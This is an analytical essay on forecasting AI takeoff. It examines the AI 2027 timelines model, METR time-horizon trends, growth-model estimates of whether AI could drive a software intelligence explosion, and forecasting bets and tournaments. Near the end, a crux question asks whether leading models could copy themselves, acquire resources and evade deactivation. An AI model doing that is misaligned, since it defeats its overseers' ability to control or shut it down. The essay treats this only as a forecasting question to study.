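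Neither argument establishes a 10% reduction per doubling, starting at a horizon of 15 minutes. An infinite endpoint requires the curve to bend somewhere, but it could stay nearly straight until just before the end. Lifland's intuition is that the bend becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. He also estimated how much harder some doublings were than others before working out what his answers implied. His comparison of hours with weeks gave a ratio of about 0.93 between one doubling and the next, and his comparison of weeks with years gave about 0.7. In the original formula, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months with the first ratio and after 15 months with the second.

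The curve also makes strange predictions near its end. With the original settings, the horizon grows from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks, even without counting any help from AI. Hardware and training data would barely change in that time, so anyone who accepts the curve has to explain what else would cause the increase.

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic put the argument from infinite horizons in a footnote, where they doubted that horizons would ever be infinite under METR's definition. By December it was their leading reason, and they wrote that the apparent acceleration in METR's data was little evidence compared with the conceptual arguments. They were entitled to change their minds, but the change means that the early dates come largely from an argument about what long tasks are like. A reader who sees a curve running through METR's points could easily think the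 dates come mainly from the data.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

Because of this, titotal advises against basing life decisions on the model. Physicists want a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a record of matching data before they rely on it, but titotal finds neither here and recommends plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

AI Futures Project answers that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades, is betting on when AI will transform the job market, even if they never think about it. The realistic alternative to a rough model is intuition alone, and AI Futures Project thinks intuition with a model is better. It agrees that plans should be robust, and adds that a robust plan has to cope with AI arriving soon.

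Publishing the model also exposed it to correction. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi jokes that the way to get a thoughtful critique is to post the wrong answer at length and then listen. Nobody outside the team could have found the nine-month error in an unpublished forecast. This is a strong reason to release the code, but it does less to justify how the forecast looked to people who never opened the code. The authors added a disclaimer in December 2025 that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", but it would have been more useful to readers in April.

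### The model of December 2025

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) presents the replacement, which covers both when a superhuman coder arrives and the takeoff that follows. In this model, horizons depend on effective compute, the computing power needed to match an AI's performance using the training methods of a fixed date. The model also represents more directly how AI speeds up research and how discoveries get harder. The simulation starts in 2012, so readers can compare its early years with what happened, and they can change the inputs on a web page.

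The authors kept the superexponential form because they found no better one that was equally simple. They set the central ratio between doublings to 0.92 and rejected 0.7 partly because it matched past horizons badly. The data therefore helped rule out 0.7, but they didn't rule out a ratio of 1, which is plain exponential growth. When one reader set the ratio to 1 on the web page, full automation of coding arrived only in 2042. The new model makes the forecast's dependence on this ratio easy to see, unlike the old one.

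### What has happened since

AI Futures Project has graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It judged that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised that to closer to 75%. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would arrive around March 2028, and at 75% around November 2027.

These dates assume that the ratio stays the same, which is doubtful. Most of the acceleration in *AI 2027* comes after 2025, so the grades mainly test predictions that someone expecting steady exponential growth could also have made. They show that *AI 2027* predicted too much too soon, but provide little evidence about whether the acceleration will come.

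METR's measurements have a similar problem. The table shows the 80% horizon on three curves that all start at 15 minutes in April 2025 and leave out any help from AI.

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.5 months | First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 49 minutes | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| October 2026 | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 7 hours |
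| April 2027 | 2.7 hours | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| April 2028 | 9 hours | 64 hours | about 9,900 hours |

After a year, the two faster curves differ by about a fifth. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) describes a correction that alone lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%.

The curves separate clearly only in 2027, and METR's tasks will be too short to measure the horizons before then. The tasks can measure horizons of up to about 16 hours at a 50% success rate. METR originally found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long, so the limit at 80% is roughly three hours. The two faster curves reach that level within about two months of each other, in the summer of 2026. To tell them apart in April 2027, METR would need many tasks that take people from tens of hours to several weeks, and it would have to pay people to do them.

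Existing measurements can still test the slowest curve, the seven-month trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of one hour. METR later put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. That is at least four doublings in about 13 months. Four doublings would take 28 months on the seven-month trend, 18 months on the 4.5-month trend, and between 15 and 16 months on the superexponential curve. A seven-month doubling time now looks too long, even allowing for one unusually strong system and a measurement at the edge of METR's range.

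A constant doubling time of about three months, which METR's January table gives for the period since 2024, also explains this result, so the result doesn't favor superexponential growth. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, close to the *AI 2027* model's starting value.

### Checks for any forecasting model

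The easiest check is to change one input at a time and see how far the forecast date moves. Lifland published a list of such changes in May 2025. The largest, a better treatment of how research gets harder, delayed the median by 13 months in the time-horizon model. Giving the 10% figure a range instead of a single value delayed it by only about one month, because values scattered around 10% speed up roughly as many runs as they slow down. The 10% figure could still matter, since measuring how much an input matters requires changing its central value.

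The next check is to replace the curve with another that fits the past data about as well. If the predicted date moves by a decade, as it can here, the forecast depends mostly on the choice of curve, and that choice needs its own justification.

A backtest should test a model on data that wasn't used to fit it. For example, one could fit each curve to the horizons of systems released before 2025 and compare its predictions with the horizons of later systems. Forecasters also have to set the rule for leaving out data before they draw the curve. The *AI 2027* graph omitted GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose horizons the authors considered too short to mean anything, and titotal noticed that the curve looked worse with them included. The authors may be right about those systems, but they would be more convincing if they had given that reason before drawing the curve. They also admit to some luck, since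 the superexponential curve matched past horizons much better after they fixed the error about AI's help with research, and they hadn't checked this before publishing.

The last check is to ask which new result would have changed the date, and by how much. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. AI Futures Project calculated that this implied a doubling time of about seven months, counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, or about four, counting from the publication of their model in April. (The second figure should be about 5.3, because they counted 1 April to 7 August as 3.2 months instead of 4.2.) The original formula reaches infinity in about 70 months with a doubling time of seven months, and in 53 months with a doubling time of 5.3. Changing the starting date for a single measurement therefore moves the end of the curve by almost a year and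 a half, so before the measurement arrives, forecasters should say which starting date they will use.

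## Finding the assumption that decides the answer in growth models

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that it might not, because research also gets harder. If AI took over AI research and its abilities grew faster than the difficulty of that research, progress would keep speeding up. Otherwise, progress would speed up only temporarily. Growth models represent this balance with one number, and much of the disagreement about a software intelligence explosion is about how to estimate it.

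### The growth equation

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a fixed stock of computers can do with it, and let L be the amount of research effort. In the standard model, which comes from the economist Charles Jones's work on innovation, software grows at a rate proportional to

L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes software grow about 52% faster. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A slows growth by about 29% unless research effort rises too.

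Now suppose that AI does all the research. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress therefore accelerates when λ is larger than β, that is, when r = λ/β is larger than 1. r is also the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

The table compares two cases in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

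| | β = 0.5, so r = 1.2 | β = 0.75, so r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 7% shorter | 11% longer |
| Time for the first two doublings | 1.9 months | 2.1 months |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 7.5 months | 16.7 months |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 16 days | 2.5 months |

After two doublings, the fast and slow cases are about five days apart. The second doubling takes 19% longer in the slow case, but current measurements are much too rough to detect the difference. For example, Forethought chose its doubling time for language models using an eight-month estimate with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. The tenth doubling takes nearly five times as long in the slow case, a difference that would be obvious, but by then software would be about a thousand times as efficient as when the process began.

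An r below 1 also doesn't guarantee a gentle takeoff. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress slows substantially. The 35% figure assumes that λ is 1. If λ were 0.6, each doubling would take about 20% longer than the one before. Someone watching that year would see very fast progress whether r was above or below 1.

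### Estimating r from human research

Nobody can measure r directly before AI does the research, so economists estimate it from what human researchers have achieved. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. In that case r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Estimates of r vary by field. The research group Epoch AI found a central value of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It found 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard logic problem. Forethought then adjusted these figures for AI in general. It thought r might be up to twice as high counting improvements made after the main training run, and perhaps twice as high again counting new abilities that efficiency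 figures miss, which gave a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because computing hardware grew throughout the period of the data but would stay fixed in a software explosion. These adjustments rest on judgement, and each is large enough to move an estimate across 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in a 2025 piece for Epoch, estimated r at 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives their range as 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers on language processing. They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computing, and the growth rates they used for it imply an r of about 0.96.

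Neither measure is clearly better. A count of language papers leaves out ideas that language researchers borrowed from image recognition, and a count of OpenAI's own inputs leaves out the academic work that OpenAI builds on. Yet one puts r well above the threshold and the other slightly below it.

### Whether labour can replace computing

So far the model has assumed that more AI researchers always means more research. But AI researchers have to run experiments, and in a software explosion they would share a fixed stock of computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how much this limit can matter, using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power.

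If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace computing well enough that the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. If it is exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but an explosion requires r multiplied by labour's share of research spending to exceed 1. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of computing eventually caps the amount of research. An explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and if they did, human researchers could have set one off by themselves.

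Ho and Whitfill made the middle assumption. They estimated that computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending at OpenAI, which leaves a third for labour, so they divided r by three. Their estimate of 1.89 becomes 0.63, and all their central estimates fall below 1. The top of their range for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07, so even this adjustment doesn't rule out an explosion.

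Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies can easily replace labour with computing, they should have used far more computing per employee as a result. Whitfill and Wu checked this with 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and estimated an elasticity of 2.58. If that estimate is right, limits on computing would not prevent an explosion.

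Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments run close to the size of the company's largest models. Researchers may need experiments of that size, which get more expensive as the models grow. With this change, the same data gave an elasticity of −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers without running more experiments would achieve nothing.

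The second estimate depends heavily on an assumed ratio of research computing to training computing. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments a company can run constant in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If the true ratio was constant, assuming the wrong value would not bias either result, but nobody has shown that it was constant.

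The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. Whitfill and Wu say that their robustness checks gave qualitatively similar results, but pricing computing differently lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67.

An elasticity slightly below 1 rules out endless acceleration but still allows a large burst of progress. If computing now accounts for two thirds of research spending, unlimited AI labour could raise effective research more than 25-fold at an elasticity of 0.89 before computing limited further gains. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit would be 1.5-fold, which rules out a large burst as well.

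Fixed hardware could also hold AI back in a way that r doesn't capture. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training algorithms improved by about 2.5 times a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5 times at small scale, so many discoveries may help only on bigger computers. In their extreme example, better algorithms help until they match the available training computing, and further discoveries then add nothing. Every estimate of r from the recent history of AI comes from years when computing was growing, so we can't tell from them what would have happened if that growth had stopped.

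### Finding the input that matters most

The basic model treats AI researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would together be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much work AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all).

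An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less computing power for its own tasks, but progress is still limited by how quickly people finish the rest. Improving only capability lets AI take on more tasks, but the same computing power has to be spread over all of them.

Tadepalli estimates r separately for efficiency and capability. In natural logarithms, efficiency improved by about 0.92 a year and research staff grew by 0.86, so r for efficiency is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. For capability, r is 3.45. This estimate combines METR's time horizons with an assumption about how research work divides into long and short tasks. Under that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that people still do.

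To see how uncertain this is, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both figures exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence.

The same draws can show which input most affects the answer. Each draw either leads to an explosion or doesn't, and researchers can calculate how much of the variation in those outcomes would disappear if they knew one input exactly. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the variation, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

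This makes the forecast much easier to test. If research staff grow about 2.4-fold a year, the efficiency of running AI has to improve by more than 2.4-fold a year to meet the first condition. Someone who expects a software explosion can state that figure in advance, and an AI company could check it.

The answer is also very close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research staff roughly triple each year, at the upper end of the estimates they cite. Putting that figure into Tadepalli's calculation lowers the efficiency result from 1.07 to 0.84, which changes the central forecast from an explosion to a fizzle.

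However, a calculation like this ranks only the inputs in the model. Tadepalli's model includes the computing that runs AI researchers, but not the computing they need for experiments and for training new models. Choosing between Whitfill and Wu's two answers therefore doesn't change the 49%, even though that choice could determine whether an explosion is possible.

### Why the curve may never become vertical

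When r is above 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date in the basic equation. In the first case in the table, this happens about 15 months after full automation. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces this result to the equation's assumption that improvement is continuous. In practice, AI improves in steps. One system has to design, train and test the next before the next can contribute, and each cycle takes time.

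Suppose each round of improvement takes at least a week. Then at most about 52 rounds fit into a year. If each round improves the AI by a finite amount, its capability is still finite at the end of the year, however large those improvements are. Progress could be very fast, but a graph of it would never become vertical.

The graph becomes vertical only if the trips shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If each takes half as long as the last, they fit, as the shrinking doublings do in the *AI 2027* timelines model. If the trips take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they also shorten towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so the graph never becomes vertical.

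Neither a shrinking doubling time nor a rising growth rate is enough to make AI infinite by a finite date. If AI doubled in one monthly round of improvement, quadrupled in the next and grew eightfold in the third, its doubling time would keep falling, but each round would still take a month. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, AI would still be finite on every date.

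It seems unlikely that every part of the loop could become almost instantaneous. Forethought's 2025 report answered a similar worry about training time by arguing that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make training three times as fast and leave a tenfold gain for a larger system. That would shorten the loop considerably, but the later essay predicts that training times will eventually reach a floor. If they do, and each trip around the loop improves AI by the same percentage, progress would speed up for a while and then settle into exponential growth at a faster rate than before.

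No measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a vertical curve, because the outcome depends on what happens all the way up, and a high r today could fall later. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a burst of acceleration could end. If a piece of software already uses computer chips at 50% of their full speed, AI can improve that part by at most a factor of two. Early acceleration would be good evidence that AI was speeding up research, but much weaker evidence that the process would sustain itself.

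The objection doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. Few people expect AI to become infinitely capable, and an AI that improved a thousandfold in a year would still be alarming. But anyone who uses the vertical curve to predict a date should also say how short they expect the loop to become.

### How strong the feedback was by 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI was already improving itself fast enough. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Models trained with twice the computing power score about 4.5 points higher, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. They also assume that software efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, which makes the return to research 1.

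On these assumptions, doubling research effort doubles software efficiency and adds 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those points must be enough to double research effort again, which means each point must raise it by about 15%.

They found weaker evidence than that. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining.

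Other measures give very different results. METR surveyed technical workers and got estimates of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Treating that as research output would give about 14% per point, which is nearly enough, but research output surely grew less than the amount of code did.

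The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how quickly algorithms improve. The table shows what their formula gives for each estimate, with everything else unchanged.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
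| 3 times (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all software) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all software) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9% is more than enough, so the conclusion reverses. Tadepalli's calculation also depended most on how fast software improves, although it used a different model and a different definition of efficiency.

The 9% is also an average. If the first eight points had added nothing to productivity and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

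### Whether the 2026 evidence separates the theories

Anthropic has also measured automation more directly. According to Tadepalli, its researchers sorted the company's work on new models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led less than 1% of its AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks and hasn't published the list of them, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

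Even if the rise is real, it should have had only a modest effect on the pace of progress so far. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly and for free, and people moved to the remaining 74%. If no task can replace another, research output would rise by at most 35%. With the degree of substitution in Tadepalli's central case, it could slightly more than double. If λ is 0.6, software would then improve between 20% and 60% faster. But software accounts for only about half of recent progress, and growing computing power accounts for the rest, so AI as a whole would improve roughly 10% to 25% faster. AI's partial help with the other tasks would add something to this.

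So far, Epoch's index shows no such increase. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an Epoch analysis with data to December 2025, found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, put the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024. An increase of 10% to 25% would raise that pace to between 15 and 18 points a year. A few months of data aren't enough to detect the difference, especially since the design of models released in the summer comes mostly from earlier work.

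The first Epoch analysis also found that progress was about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This acceleration began when AI was doing very little AI research, so the feedback loop can't have been its main cause. An acceleration supports the theory of a software explosion only if AI's contribution to research explains it.

The main theories did not predict different figures for 2026. Forethought expected progress to speed up as AI took over more research, but did not say how large the speedup would be at a 26% share. *AI 2027* placed most of its acceleration after full automation of coding. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the main limits to come from outside the laboratory, so a rising share of automated research doesn't contradict them either. What happened could have been highly probable under each theory, so the Bayes factors between them are close to one.

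The growth equation does suggest a more revealing comparison, between the pace of progress and the growth of research effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI is adding greatly to research effort and progress still doesn't speed up after a reasonable delay, research must be getting harder faster than the optimistic estimates of r assume. If AI is adding little, steady progress isn't evidence about r. Someone who expects an explosion should therefore say in advance how long the delay could be. Otherwise, they could dismiss any year of steady progress as too early to count.

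An r below 1 would refute only the theory that software alone can drive an explosion. Better AI also earns money, which companies can spend on more computers to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues show that this wider loop can sustain an acceleration even when the software loop can't. It would work more slowly, because companies have to build the chips and data centres. A theorist who switched to the wider loop after r turned out to be below 1 would be defending a different theory.

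### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers can learn little more from historical data and should run experiments. One experiment would measure how much of AI's progress came from better training data. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on both old and new data, and compare the results. If most of the gains came from the data, AI that was good at inventing algorithms would speed up progress less than current growth models assume. But AI might also be able to produce better data, so this result would not rule out an explosion.

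A second experiment would give research teams different computing budgets at random and compare how much they discover. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's data, where companies choose their own mix of staff and computers. If teams with small budgets discovered nearly as much as teams with large ones, computing would probably not be a serious bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of labour too, and using AI researchers in place of people to keep the cost down. An even cheaper version would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing, and with both. If they expected little from either alone but a great deal from both, that would support the lower of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, although managers' guesses would be much weaker evidence than a trial.

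The third proposal is to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. This would help to show which of Whitfill and Wu's two inputs to use. If small runs reliably predict large ones, AI researchers could learn a great deal from a fixed stock of computers, and raw computing power would be a sensible input. If they don't, the number of large experiments matters more. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But predicting how one design behaves as it grows is easier than predicting which of many new designs will work best at full size. Testing the harder kind of prediction would require enough computing power for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

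## Setting rival theories against each other in advance

Ho and Whitfill's experiments would settle little if each side could explain any result afterwards. Theorists can prevent this by forecasting the answers to the same questions before anyone knows them, but few questions distinguish between two theories of takeoff.

### Choosing the question

A question that tests rival theories needs an answer that both sides can agree on when it comes. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, write that a forecasting target usually has to be well specified and unambiguous to have any value. The rival theories also have to assign different probabilities to the possible answers, since otherwise the Bayes factor is one. Finally, the answer has to arrive early enough to affect what people do.

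The difference in probabilities also has to come from the theories. Suppose a gradualist and a believer in fast takeoff disagree about next year's sales of household robots, but only the gradualist works in robotics. The answer will mostly show who knows more about robots. One way to check is to ask several people from each camp. If their forecasts vary as much within each camp as between the two, the question isn't testing the theories.

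These requirements conflict. Theories of takeoff differ most about the years around takeoff, so the questions that separate them well tend to resolve late.

### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky failed to agree on wider bets in 2021, but they found one question with a deadline, which was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. The olympiad is a yearly contest of six problems for school students. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to its time limits. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in early 2022, Christiano put the probability at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

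A gold would double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, which is one bit of evidence, because he gave it a probability of 16% and Christiano gave it 8%. If no AI won gold, the result would favour Christiano by only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits, because both men expected that outcome. Even if Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, the bet would favour him by an average of only 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or 0.05 bits. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take nearly 90 independent bets like this one.

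Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit of credit for a gold, and invited him to state a higher probability if so. Yudkowsky kept to 16%. A forecast of one in three would have gained him about two bits if there was a gold and lost him nearly half a bit if there wasn't.

Christiano also wrote that a gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, his term for a fast one, from 30% to perhaps 50%. Taking that as 50%, and the overall chance of a gold as 8%, he must have given a gold about a 13% chance if takeoff was going to be hard and 6% if it wasn't. Four years without a gold should therefore have lowered his 30% to about 28%.

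AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which earned Yudkowsky his bit. One commenter on Christiano's post doubted that OpenAI's result met the terms of the bet, but another later wrote that the prediction market on the question had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

It is much less clear that the result supported Yudkowsky's theory of takeoff. Christiano wrote in advance that the bet mostly tested his own intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. It had also attracted little investment, so a surprise there would not show whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. Christiano first suggested that a gold should give Yudkowsky's forecasts twice the weight of his own. A reader thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

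How people arrived at their numbers supports this objection. Christiano had raised his estimate a lot after looking up past problems and the scores needed for medals, which have nothing to do with takeoff. A former contestant who had served on the jury of a similar competition pointed out that algebra software could already solve most olympiad geometry problems. Another reader put gold at 30% on intuition alone. On the prediction market, one user bet the price down from 58% to 40% and called it a steal. None of these people needed a theory of takeoff to get closer to the truth than Yudkowsky.

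The bet's outcome also did not depend on whether lesser results came before the gold. A Google DeepMind system had reached silver-medal standard in 2024, though it took longer than the contest allows, and Christiano had said that a silver would not surprise him. A gold a year after a silver looks less like a leap than a gold with nothing before it.

### Tournaments and panels

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put many questions to 169 participants from June to October 2022. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts on general topics. The organisers rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did little to change either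 group's forecasts. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, compares these answers with the forecasts. Four of the questions were about AI benchmarks, counting the olympiad as a benchmark. The other three benchmarks were MATH (contest problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

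| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Odds in favour of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 to 1 |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 to 1 |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 to 1 |

Christiano's losing 8% was about three and a half times the superforecasters' figure, so he would have won the same bet against them.

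If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, or six bits. But all four reflect rapid improvement in language models, so the real weight of the evidence is much lower. Experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and their forecasts on those questions were further from the truth. These may not have been the same experts, but a general optimism about technology would explain both records without any special insight into AI.

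Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also checked whether the people with the best short-run records gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, and found correlations close to zero. So we can't settle the dispute over long-run risk by believing whoever has forecast best so far. These results are a weak test of anyone's theory of AI, though, because skill at predicting, for example, the price of hydrogen has little to do with takeoff.

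Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and this result matters more for takeoff. Short-run accuracy may mostly reflect a willingness to follow trends, whereas theories of takeoff disagree about when the trends will break.

The institute now also runs a standing panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates are conditional on its arrival before 2100, and the definition requires AI to outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating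 progress.

That is a reason to give less weight to the panel's late dates, but it isn't evidence that takeoff will be fast. When AI reaches human level is a separate question from how long it then takes to go far beyond it. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2050 and a week-long takeoff, or human-level AI in 2028 and a ten-year takeoff. A median also mixes people who hold different theories. The institute could learn more about takeoff by first asking panellists how long they expect it to last, then grouping them by their answers and reporting each group's short-run accuracy.

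### Searching for cruxes

After the tournament, the institute tried to find out what the disagreement was about. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The project brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in spring 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31.

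The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Some of those who became less worried attributed the change to the public reaction to GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

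The participants and organisers also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. They collected about 250 ideas. The best one was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation.

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by pairing every sceptic with every worried participant and calculating how far apart each pair would be, on average, once they knew the answer. They called this the question's value of discrimination. The calculation for the median pair, whom they called Blake and Yael, goes as follows.

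| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into 22% using the geometric mean of the odds. They put the expected gap at 21.48 points, so the best crux they could find would remove about 5% of the disagreement. (The rounded figures in the table give 21.7 points, a reduction nearer 4.5%.) The gap would narrow if METR finds nothing, because Yael would then worry less, and widen if METR reports a positive finding.

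The effect is small partly because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't also expect to change their mind much. If they thought there was more than a 10% chance that they would later put it at 1% or higher, their present figure would already have to be above 0.1%. No one asked what would happen if several cruxes were resolved in the same direction. Ten independent questions that each closed 5% of the remaining gap would together close about 40% of the original gap, but answers about AI are unlikely to be independent.

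Two groups can also disagree sharply about a question that isn't a crux for either. The table gives each group's median probability for four of the questions and shows how strongly each answer would favour one group's forecast over the other's.

| Question | Worried | Sceptics | Yes favours the worried by | No favours the sceptics by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
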